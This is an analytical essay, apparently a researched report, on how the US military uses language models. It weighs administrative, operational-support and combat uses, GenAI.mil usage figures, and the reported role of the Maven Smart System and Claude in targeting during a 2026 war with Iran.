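# Administrative and Combat Uses of Language Models in the Military, and What They Say About the Balance of Power

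## What counts as administrative use, and what counts as combat use?

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, summarize and answer questions. Recent models can also work as agents, carrying out tasks with other software, such as searching a database and filling in a form. The most capable general models come from a few companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

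Armed forces now use these commercial models on a large scale. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since that year) opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its workforce access to the models. The portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Officers also follow battles and pick targets with software that includes AI.

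Some analysts make a serious case that these ties between labs and the military reveal little about who would win a war. The Department of Defense employs about three million people and produces an enormous amount of paperwork, which language models are good at. Staff use them to draft memos, summarize email and search regulations, much as the staff of a bank or an insurance company do. On this view, AI is what the defense analyst Paul Scharre calls a "general-purpose enabling technology" (quoted in *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Scharre compares it with electricity, computers and the internal combustion engine, and large institutions of every kind adopt technologies like these. A contract between a lab and a defense ministry would then show that the ministry is modernizing its offices, but not that its forces had become any harder to beat.

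Officials made the factual part of this case well before GenAI.mil opened. In July 2024 Air Force Major Michael Kanaan spoke to the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department on technology. He was a deputy chief information officer at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his prediction that the most profound effects of AI would come "in the back-office functions, at least in the short term". He thought people overlooked this area because it lacked the glamour of warfighting. Such tasks were also easier to start with and less risky.

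Kanaan's forecast was about AI in general and only for the short term. Some of his examples are plainly office work: personnel staff generating templates, budget staff removing duplicate effort, and chaplains writing better sermons. But he also named intelligence analysts translating foreign languages, pilots scheduling sorties (single flights by single aircraft), and depots managing maintenance. It is important, but not obvious, whether scheduling combat flights counts as administrative work.

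### A fact and an inference

The view that ties between AI labs and militaries mean little combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is the factual claim that most military use of frontier models is administrative. The second is the inference that the ties therefore don't indicate a shift in combat power.

Language models could change the balance of power even if militaries use them mostly for administration. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests to a model concern paperwork, and the other five help a headquarters find targets twice as fast. The force would still have become more dangerous. Help with the paperwork might matter too, if it freed enough trained people for other duties. Conversely, combat units could be the heaviest users of language models without changing the odds in a war, because the other side had bought equally good tools.

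Usage figures can therefore settle only the factual claim. Testing the inference requires evidence on how staff work contributes to fighting strength and on what rival states are doing.

The inference also relies on the idea of a signpost, a military planning term for an observable event, chosen in advance, that should change a forecaster's estimate of which future is coming. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 handbook that grew out of work for the US military, illustrates the idea with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast that morning of evening rain is a signpost that the table may need to move indoors. News that the restaurant has printed new menus is just as easy to observe, but it carries no information about rain. Analysts who discount the labs' defense ties are in effect assuming that a new contract, like the new menus, carries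 no information about which future is coming.

The signpost is supposed to track combat power. The U.S. Army's 2022 operations manual, *FM 3-0*, defines combat power as all the destructive and disruptive force that a unit can apply against an enemy at a given time, or more simply as "the ability to fight". Since wars last longer than single engagements, a full measure also has to include how long a military can keep fighting.

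The military balance is the relative ability of rival states to win a war against each other. It changes only when one side gains more than the other. If the United States and China both learned to plan air raids in half the time, each would have more combat power, but the balance between them might not change.

### Three classes of use

Much of the public argument relies on two categories, "administrative" and "combat", but a large share of military work is neither. Adding a third category makes the argument easier to follow.

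Administrative use means using language models to help run the institution: drafting, personnel matters, budgets, contracting and routine reports. This work goes on whether or not the country is fighting. Operational support means using them for a particular military operation, short of choosing targets. For example, a model might help an analyst read reports on enemy movements or help a planner work out how to get fuel to an airfield. Combat use means using language models in choosing or ranking targets, matching weapons to targets, or directing weapons.

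Whether a use counts as administrative or combat depends on what the output is for, and a product's name and marketing are poor guides to that. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that, in ethics and law, a system by itself rarely reveals whether its use is permissible, and the context usually matters far more. For example, when the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the platform in its headline as built for "warfighter needs", but presented the rollout as a push into everyday military work.

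Other writers draw the lines differently. Wood and colleagues arrange military AI roughly by its distance from the fighting. Autonomous weapons and systems that nominate targets are closest, followed by maintenance, aerial refueling and wargames, and then by tools for searching policy documents and answering email. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a report from the Wharton business school, divides functions into only two groups, "administrative (non-warfighting)" and "mission (direct warfighting)". A supply planner fits neither group well, because the work is related to warfighting but isn't direct warfighting.

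David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws a different line. He told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. This distinction is useful for thinking about human responsibility, but it doesn't separate administrative use from combat use. A model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve only supports the kill chain, but that is still combat use. An assurance that humans make the final decision could therefore be true of any mix of administrative and combat uses.

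### The Department of Defense's own list

The department has published its own division of uses, which began with Task Force Lima. The deputy secretary of defense set up the task force within the CDAO in August 2023 to develop, evaluate and monitor generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), and language models in particular. The following February, Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024) described a focus on routine tasks, such as summarizing email so that staff need not read every message.

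The task force's final view was broader. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) includes among its key findings "widespread opportunities for operational and administrative applications", all of which would need experiments before they worked. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, told reporters that the group had spent 12 months analyzing hundreds of tasks and had sorted them into 15 areas under two headings, according to DefenseScoop. The task force closed in December 2024. A new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took over its list and runs trial projects in the areas the task force identified.

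The table lists all 15 areas as they appear on the page for CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. The right-hand column sorts them by the purpose of the work.

| Department's heading | Area | Class of use, by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Command and control, decision support | Operational support or combat use |
| Warfighting | Operational planning | Operational support, unless the plan assigns targets |
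| Warfighting | Logistics | Operational support |
| Warfighting | Weapons development and testing | No clean fit: it serves future wars |
| Warfighting | Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Combat use, if the systems carry or guide weapons |
| Warfighting | Intelligence activities | Operational support, or combat use when it feeds targeting |
| Warfighting | Information operations | Operational support |
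| Warfighting | Cyber operations | Operational support or combat use |
| Enterprise management | Financial systems | Administrative use |
| Enterprise management | Human resources | Administrative use |
| Enterprise management | Enterprise logistics and supply chain | Administrative use, or operational support in wartime |
| Enterprise management | Health care information management | Administrative use |
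| Enterprise management | Legal analysis and compliance | Administrative use, unless lawyers are reviewing an operation |
| Enterprise management | Procurement processes | Administrative use |
| Enterprise management | Software development and cybersecurity | Depends on what the software does |

Eight areas fall under warfighting and seven under enterprise management, so the department was not treating language models as mainly an office tool. But the list only records where officials saw promise in 2024. It doesn't include how often anyone uses a model in these areas, so the counts don't show which category has more use.

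Logistics appears under both headings. So does work on computer networks, as cyber operations under one and cybersecurity under the other. Intelligence counts entirely as warfighting, although a few months earlier Kanaan, an official of the same office, had given translation by intelligence analysts as an example of simple back-office work.

The headings have since changed. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called, set out an AI strategy in a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026. It divides seven lead projects among warfighting, intelligence and enterprise. Intelligence now has its own heading, but one project under it, Open Arsenal, is aimed at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". GenAI.mil is listed under enterprise, but the memo calls for the portal to reach all three million personnel "at all classification levels", including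 people who work with secret material on current operations. The enterprise label is therefore good evidence of how the department manages the portal, but weaker evidence of what people do with it.

### Why intelligence and logistics decide the answer

A small calculation shows how much depends on these two areas. The numbers are invented. Suppose that military staff send 100 requests to language models, of which 45 concern personnel, budgets and other paperwork, 20 concern logistics, 25 concern intelligence analysis, and 10 concern operational planning and targeting. The share of administrative use then depends on the definition:

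| What counts as administrative | Administrative share |
|---|---|
| Paperwork only | 45% |
| Paperwork and logistics | 65% |
| Paperwork and intelligence | 70% |
| Paperwork, logistics and intelligence | 90% |

An official could report that 90 of 100 requests are administrative, and a critic could reply that most of the same requests support operations.

There are good reasons not to class intelligence as administrative. The U.S. Army treats it as one of six warfighting functions, alongside command and control, movement and maneuver, fires, sustainment and protection. By the Army's account, intelligence determines how and where a force can best strike an enemy's weaknesses, and it includes support to targeting. Wood and colleagues likewise treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as related forms of decision support. But intelligence agencies are also bureaucracies, and some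 of their work is far from any battle. Formatting an annual report on another country's defense budget, for example, is administrative, but such tasks do not justify classing the whole field that way.

Logistics is harder to classify as administrative or combat use. Army doctrine puts it within sustainment, the function that limits how far and how long a force can operate. Large-scale combat can use up the ammunition stocks of a corps or division in 72 to 96 hours, according to the same manual. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in *Beyond Targeting* that if AI helps artillery units find and hit targets faster, the guns will run out of shells sooner unless resupply also speeds up. Yet planning resupply looks a lot like office work. Much of the data sits in slides and in spreadsheets that each unit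 keeps in its own way, and planners have to collect it before they can send out trucks.

A language model's share of this work will look even more clerical. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about uses in military logistics. Copilot's answer was that language models on their own suit text analysis, question answering and documentation, and that anything more requires a connection to other tools. A chatbot's account of its own uses is weak evidence, but the answer is plausible, and it means that an observer who sees only the text could easily mistake wartime resupply for routine paperwork. Plenty of logistics is routine, though. A depot that orders uniforms for next year's recruits is running an institution, so Task Force Lima had reason to list logistics twice.

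Administrative and combat use should remain separate classes, even though administrative work can add to combat power. The Army's manual states that all warfighting functions "contribute to generating and applying combat power", and Wood and colleagues call an effective bureaucracy a core component of an effective military. But if every contribution counted as combat use, no use would be purely administrative. A chaplain's sermon would count along with an airstrike, and the claim of fact would be false by definition. The size of each contribution is a separate question for evidence. Good payroll software may well help an army fight, which is a reason to doubt the inference, but payroll is still an administrative use.

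### The same summary in four offices

Summarizing documents is among the most common uses of language models, and it shows why a description of the task is not enough to classify the use. A model does nearly the same work when it summarizes a secret intelligence report as when it summarizes a logistics inventory. In 2023 analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, placed both in the simplest of three tiers of military use, Breaking Defense reported.

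Four military offices might each give a model 40 reports and ask for a one-page summary. A personnel board uploads performance reviews of officers up for promotion. A supply depot uploads inspection and stock reports. An intelligence desk uploads accounts from informants and reconnaissance flights, and a targeting cell (the team that prepares strikes for a commander's approval) uploads everything known about one building. The four requests might be worded identically, and in each case the model reads the text, picks out what seems important and writes a page.

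Suppose the model in each office leaves out one important sentence. The promotion board never learns that a superior withdrew a bad review, and a good officer misses a promotion but has time to appeal. The depot overlooks a failed inspection and ships a batch of faulty fuzes, which a unit discovers when it unpacks or fires them. The intelligence desk misses a warning that one informant has been wrong before, so the commander expects an attack from the wrong direction. The targeting cell never learns that families moved into a building last week, and a strike on it may kill them.

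Saving time also has different effects in administrative and combat use. If a model saves three hours, a promotion board finishes earlier in the day, but a targeting cell may be able to strike a missile launcher before it drives away.

A classification by purpose makes the board's summary administrative use and the targeting cell's summary combat use. The intelligence desk's summary is operational support if it informs a particular operation. The depot's summary is administrative when the depot is restocking shelves in peacetime and operational support when it is supplying a brigade at the front, though the staff might use the same form for both. A usage log that records only "summarization" would put all four uses in the same category.

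Administrative errors can also cause harm. Wood and colleagues warn that language models can replace a term in a policy document with one that means nearly the same in ordinary speech but something else in law. Staff who relied on the altered text could act illegally, and in some cases dangerously. An administrative error usually goes through more people and takes longer to hurt anyone than a combat error does.

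### Four ways to measure "most"

Even with the classes fixed, "most use is administrative" can mean several things, because one can count users, prompts, money or consequences.

User counts are the easiest measure to obtain, and they tend to favor the administrative side. GenAI.mil had 2 million users in one week. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's command software for merging intelligence data and supporting targeting, had 20,000 active users in 2025, according to an official figure that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite. The ratio of about 100 to 1 is only a rough guide to the mix of uses, because the figures come from different years, some people may use both systems, and an intelligence analyst who logs in to GenAI.mil counts as one of its users whatever the work is about. Any armed force also has far more people at desks than in targeting cells, so administrative users would probably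 far outnumber combat users even if the models mattered greatly in battle.

Counting prompts, the individual requests that people send to a model, gives a better idea of how much work the models do than counting users, because a headcount treats someone who tried the portal once the same as someone who uses it all day. Agents complicate the count, since one instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of further requests that no person typed. A system that passes every incoming intelligence report through a model could also generate more requests than a large office. The number of instructions people give is the better measure of how they spend their time, while the total number of requests better measures how much the models are used.

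Spending shows what the institution is willing to pay for, and it can give a different result from the other counts. A chat tool for a clerk may cost little per person, while a system that works with secret data and connects to command software needs engineers, security approval and long testing. A small group of operational users could therefore account for a large part of the spending. Contracts are also hard to divide among the three classes, because when a department buys general access to a model, the same price covers its use by the promotion board and the targeting cell.

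Language models affect the military balance through the consequences of their use, which are also the hardest thing to measure. In 2024 Kanaan forecast that the deepest effects would be in the back office, which is a bolder claim than that most users would work there. A million shorter emails may matter less to the outcome of a war than one better list of targets, or they may matter more, if they give thousands of skilled people an extra hour a day. In the Department of War memo of January 2026, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to establish metrics for both "usage" and "mission impact", and to base future funding mainly on them. Software can log usage automatically, but to measure the impact of a summary, someone has to work out what the commander would have decided without it.

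## What do Pentagon staff do with GenAI.mil?

As far as outsiders can tell, Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil mostly for paperwork. It is the Department of Defense's largest known deployment of language models, so it is the main evidence for the claim that most military use is administrative. Officials have released many counts of users and prompts, and they and their staff have described particular tasks. But officials have not released a breakdown of prompts by purpose, so nobody outside the department can check the claim.

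### The portal and the tools it replaced

GenAI.mil went live on 9 December 2025 with one family of models, Google's Gemini. Staff found a pop-up on their work computers reading "I want YOU to use AI", and people in one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked, a senior official recalled in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce the same day that he expected everyone to "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the department's research and engineering office, described how leaders were steering work into the portal as "cattle-driving", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

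The portal works much like a commercial chatbot. Users can chat with a model, upload files and search the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The model can also look up passages in a user's documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). The Department of War has since moved its policy search tool, GAMECHANGER, into the portal.

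Only people with a military access card and a connection to the unclassified network can log in to GenAI.mil, according to Joint Base San Antonio. They may enter "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. They may not enter secret intelligence reports or targeting files, so anyone who uses a language model on such material has to do it elsewhere. Usage figures for GenAI.mil will therefore make language model use look more administrative than it is across the department, at least until the department carries out its plan to put frontier models on secret networks.

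The Department of War added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, also for unclassified work only. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department had promised Anthropic's Claude too, but a dispute over limits on military use kept Claude off the portal. The department said in its announcement that the military version of ChatGPT supports "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Planning and logistics may be operational support rather than office work.

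Many staff had used language models at work before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, built on customized versions of publicly available models. The Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025 over security and data concerns, and the Air Force shut it down at the end of 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. One defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" that the new portal could do less than NIPRGPT. By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had nonetheless made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

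### How many people use it?

Officials usually measure the growth in the department's AI use from 80,000 users, but they give different dates for that figure. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, on 12 June 2026 that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million six months later, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. His deputy, James Mazol, dates the 80,000 almost a year earlier, to the start of the second Trump administration, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*.

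Both dates are hard to reconcile with the Air Force's numbers. NIPRGPT alone attracted more than 80,000 users in its first three months, in 2024, and 700,000 people across the department had tried it by the time it closed. The 1,775% rise in the headline of *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) is growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million users, and Rogelberg took the 80,000 to cover only commercial tools. Growth from 700,000 would be about 114%. That comparison isn't exact either, because the 700,000 includes everyone who ever tried NIPRGPT, while Michael may have meant people who were using AI at the time.

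The later counts are closer together, although they don't all measure the same thing. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, gave the July figure (Edwards, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million unique users | The department | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million separate users | Jacob Glassman | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million users, 57 million prompts | Research and engineering office | CDO Magazine |
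| 12 June | 1.5 million people using AI "every day" | Emil Michael | DefenseScoop |
| Early July | 1.7 million users | Cameron Stanley | Edwards |
| 22 September | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | James Mazol | Harper |
| 24 September | More than 2 million users in one week | Cameron Stanley | Graham |

Michael's "every day" is the most doubtful of these. Some reporters took it literally. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), for example, reported that the portal had 1.5 million daily users, but three months later Mazol counted only about 500,000 people who used it almost daily. Michael may also have been counting more than one tool, since Executive Gov listed 1.5 million AI users across the department and 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil.

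The two September figures conflict more sharply. A portal can't have 2 million users in one week if only 1.7 million people have ever used it, and officials gave these numbers within about two days of each other. Mazol was most likely repeating the July total, which was out of date by then. ChatGPT and Grok had become available three weeks earlier and may have brought in new users. The weekly count may also include some people twice, for instance if they opened two of the three models. Officials have not explained the difference.

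If the higher figure is right, about two-thirds of a workforce of 3 million used the portal in a single week. That would be very fast adoption for any large employer, but some staff logged in because the defense secretary told them to, and most of these counts include people who did so only once. Glassman called the share of staff on the portal "an interesting indicator", but said he cared more about gains in efficiency. He doubted that the share would ever reach 100%, since the department employs many mechanics who don't spend their days at a computer.

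### About two prompts a week

According to the May figures, 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, or about 44 each. The portal had been open for about 23 weeks, so the average user sent roughly two prompts a week. Some users joined late, and allowing for that might bring the rate closer to three. Someone who relies on a chatbot for real work can send that many in a few minutes.

The same figures show that most users can't have used the portal daily in that period. It had 1.1 million users by early February, and about 80 weekdays passed between then and the May count. One prompt from each of those users every weekday would have totaled about 88 million, not counting prompts from December and January.

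An average can also hide very uneven use. If 500,000 heavy users sent 90% of the 57 million prompts, they would have sent about 100 each, and the other 800,000 people about seven each, in more than five months. The 90% is invented, but this pattern would fit Mazol's description of a large minority of "power users" among many occasional ones.

Use was probably rising by the summer. In June, Hegseth cited 77 million prompts, 20 million more than the May figure, while the user count was still 1.3 million. The prompt total comes from *GenAI.mil*, a Google-sponsored article on the website of AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. No later prompt total is available to compare with the 2 million weekly users, so it is unclear whether the new users use the portal heavily or only visit briefly.

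### The tasks that staff describe

The most useful accounts come from users DefenseScoop interviewed in the portal's first days, most of them anonymously. They mentioned awards packages, emails, memos, performance reviews and orders as uses. A reservist used Gemini to help with 60-day training plans and found them acceptable, though they lacked the Army's standard terms and contained some generic filler. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company. He drafted an outline, told the model what to include, and found that the result covered points he hadn't thought of. He warned that the output needs checking.

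Most of these tasks are administrative. The orders and operating procedures are harder to classify, because an infantry company's procedures might cover anything from cleaning the barracks to moving under fire. Some interviewees were already worried about less clerical uses, such as risk assessments for a rifle range or weather analyses for drone flights, where an unnoticed mistake could injure someone.

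Officials describe similar uses. Michael's first example was writing a job description. He said he was talking for now about "the average employee", not troops in Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. DefenseScoop illustrated its report with a photograph of a contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas, who uses generative AI in contract support. An OpenAI source told Vincent that staff could use ChatGPT for repetitive tasks such as travel forms.

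Use has also spread beyond headquarters offices to combat units. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a GenAI.mil task force is streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. This isn't evidence of combat use, since paratroopers also have performance reviews and supply forms.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. People who talk to reporters about a new tool are not a random sample of its users, and officials promoting it choose examples that listeners will recognize. No published audit, survey or usage log appears to sort GenAI.mil prompts by task. The closest substitute is a remark about the portal's predecessor, NIPRGPT. Alexis Bonnell, then chief information officer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that people mainly used it to summarize and draft documents and get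 help with code, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. She also said that most of them had gone beyond simple questions and set the tool up with documents for their own jobs, Military Times (2024) reported. These descriptions leave out the purpose of the work, so they can't be used to separate administrative use from operational support.

The department probably has better data. An Air Force spokesperson said that NIPRGPT had been instrumental in collecting "real-world usage data", and Michael said that his office does case studies of what people use GenAI.mil for. A breakdown of uses may still be slow to appear. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In June, the DoW Office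 of Inspector General began a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations, but its *Project Announcement* (2026) does not mention GenAI.mil.

### From 200 hours to five

The best-known claim about the portal is that it can cut the staff time needed to write an annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Michael, who made the claim, described an employee who gives the model the source papers and lets it write the draft. He didn't name the report, and he was speaking in the voice of a typical user, so it isn't clear whether anyone measured either number, or whether the five hours include checking the draft and getting it approved.

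Glassman told a similar story in April. A short-staffed team owed Congress a report, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't identify the report either, and the team was judging its own work.

The claim is believable for some reports. An annual report often repeats much of the previous year's text, and language models are good at combining many documents into a draft. The saving would still be modest for an institution of this size. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Rogelberg cites. If each had taken 200 hours and now took five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 135 full-time employees out of around 3 million.

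Larger time savings would have to come from small chores that nearly everyone does. Jonathan Hudgins, a manager at Google's public sector business and an Air Force Reserve officer, says in the AFCEA article that administrative tasks take two to three hours of a service member's day. Even a small cut in that time, across a million people, would far exceed any time saved on reports to Congress. Nobody has published a measurement of such a cut, and Glassman doesn't expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared this to measuring what the department gained when it replaced typewriters with personal computers.

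Some of the time saved may also be making up for lost staff. Glassman linked the push for AI to the department's deferred resignation program, under which it "lost some really, really good people", and to the extra work from the war with Iran. If a team loses a third of its members and uses a model to finish its report on time, it has kept up with its duties but has no spare hours for other work.

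### What the agents do

In March 2026 the Department of War released a tool that lets staff build custom AI assistants, or agents, without writing code, MeriTalk reported. Staff had built 100,000 agents by 23 April, according to Glassman, and the department later spoke of "hundreds of thousands" in the portal's first six months. One could infer from these numbers that software is taking over a good deal of military work.

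The May figures included about 870,000 agent sessions. If there were only 100,000 agents by then, each had run fewer than nine times on average, and if there were more agents, the average was lower. Many were probably experiments that their makers tried a few times and dropped. An agent built without code can also be simple, such as a saved set of instructions for turning rough notes into an award nomination.

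Hudgins says that the agents he sees are generally low-risk and administrative, and that people still review their output. He knows both the product and the military, so his view deserves some weight. But Google supplies Gemini to the portal and paid for the article in which he said this, and he can't have seen more than a small part of several hundred thousand agents. In the same article, his colleague Joshua Marcuse describes a use that would count as operational support, in which models combine satellite images, maps and intercepted signals to find, for example, a pilot floating in the ocean. Marcuse offered it as an illustration of what the technology can do, and much of the data would be too secret for GenAI.mil as it stands.

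Computing power may limit how widely staff use agents, because an agent working through a task in many steps needs more of it than a model answering a single question. Stanley said in September that the department was rethinking how it brings agents into its work, and that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants staff to use models no larger than the job requires.

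### An action officer's account

*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an article on the defense website War on the Rocks, describes the work of action officers, the staff who handle the Pentagon's daily business. Samuel Canter, a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon who has done this job himself, says that action officers perform "essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1996 or 1956": they make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices.

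Canter published this on 10 September, two months after GenAI.mil had reached about 1.7 million users by Stanley's count. He gives no usage data and never mentions the portal, so his article is one experienced person's opinion. He also wants agencies to automate more, which gives him a reason to stress how little has changed. But he isn't skeptical of the technology, and his account of how staff work moves through the Pentagon helps explain how so many people could adopt it while little changed.

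He divides a typical assignment into five stages. A requirement comes in, someone assigns it to an office, an officer analyzes the problem, the office delivers a paper or briefing, and someone makes sure the decision is carried out. Nearly all the success stories about GenAI.mil concern the fourth stage. Suppose a paper takes eight weeks from first request to final signature, and drafting takes one of them. A model that cuts drafting to a day still leaves seven weeks of waiting, routing and negotiation.

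Canter illustrates this with a failed assignment he once received, a plan to merge operational and intelligence reports into a new decision tool. It arrived weeks late because several offices had received it by mistake and each held it for days. The official who ordered it had signed the memo just before leaving the job. The plan relied on technical systems that didn't exist, and no one was assigned to follow up. He thinks AI could have sent the assignment to the right office faster than a person would, and could have helped with parts of the analysis. The project would still have failed, and too much automation might have made a bad idea look sound.

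Canter's account is compatible with the officials' figures, because he describes the kinds of duties people have, while Michael and Glassman describe how fast people can do some of them. An action officer who drafts a briefing with Gemini has the same duty as before but may finish it sooner. The average of two prompts a week in the portal's first months is also consistent with a workforce still doing most of its work the old way.

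## What have language models done in combat operations?

US forces have used at least one language model in combat. The evidence comes mostly from the Maven Smart System, since GenAI.mil runs only on the unclassified network. Commanders relied on Maven to find and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and the system has included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. Several news organizations report that Claude helped with the targeting. It is unclear how much of that work Claude did, and nobody has shown that it changed the course of the war.

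### From drone footage to target lists

The Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could sort through surveillance footage from drones, other aircraft and satellites. The software used image recognition (also called computer vision), in which a model learns from many images to mark vehicles or people in new footage. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project, said the goal was that people "didn't just have to stare at a screen 16 hours a day", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

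This image recognition reached the battlefield years before any language model. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says it arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two of the men inside. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm laborers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim.

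The Maven Smart System grew out of this project and does more than recognize objects. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on a map. According to Stanley, whose account Klare (2026) relays in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an officer picks a target on the screen, and the software identifies the unit best placed to strike it. The software then proposes plans of attack, including which munitions to use, and the officer selects one. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

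*AI in Iran*, from the defense market research firm Forecast International, describes the older targeting process that Maven compresses. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target with a munition. A lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff break the plan down into orders for aircraft up to two days ahead. A commentator quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls targeting "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". Many of its steps consist of reading, comparing and writing documents, so a tool that is good at paperwork could also be useful for combat.

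In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's existing platform to process large amounts of complex data. According to Klare, commanders can now ask the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

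### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Experts cited in RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) put this at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The total had passed 5,500 by 11 March and 13,000 after 38 days. In a White House tally that Klare cites, these included 1,500 air defense targets, 1,450 industrial sites, and more than 2,000 command-and-control sites.

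These totals imply that US forces slowed from hitting about 460 targets a day in the first 12 days of the war to about 290 a day in the remaining 26.

Maven use also grew quickly. James Mazol said that about 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). GenAI.mil, the office portal, has 2 million weekly users, or about 20 for every Maven user. Using the 2025 Maven figure, the ratio was 100 to 1. The new figure is still a poor count of combat users of language models, because it includes people at the National Guard Bureau and others who may use Maven for supply or budget data. Officials also have not said how many Maven users work with a language model.

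The other combat operation in which the military reportedly used Claude is the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, before the war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported this use, but NPR had not confirmed it when Michigan Public (2026) carried NPR's story. Claude could have helped choose the route in or just summarized a few background reports, and without such details we can't learn much from the raid about the model's value.

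### What officials have confirmed

Officials have confirmed that AI, including Maven, supported the strikes on Iran, but they have said little about Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. He said the tools could cut work that took hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name any system. In May, Stanley credited Maven with supporting strike missions "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days", Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

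Two days before the war began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly said that Claude was used for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Most of this is operational support, but intelligence analysis and planning can both inform targeting. Amodei was in a dispute with the department over limits on Claude's use, which gave him a reason to stress how useful it was. Anthropic may not be able to add much about the war itself. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them.

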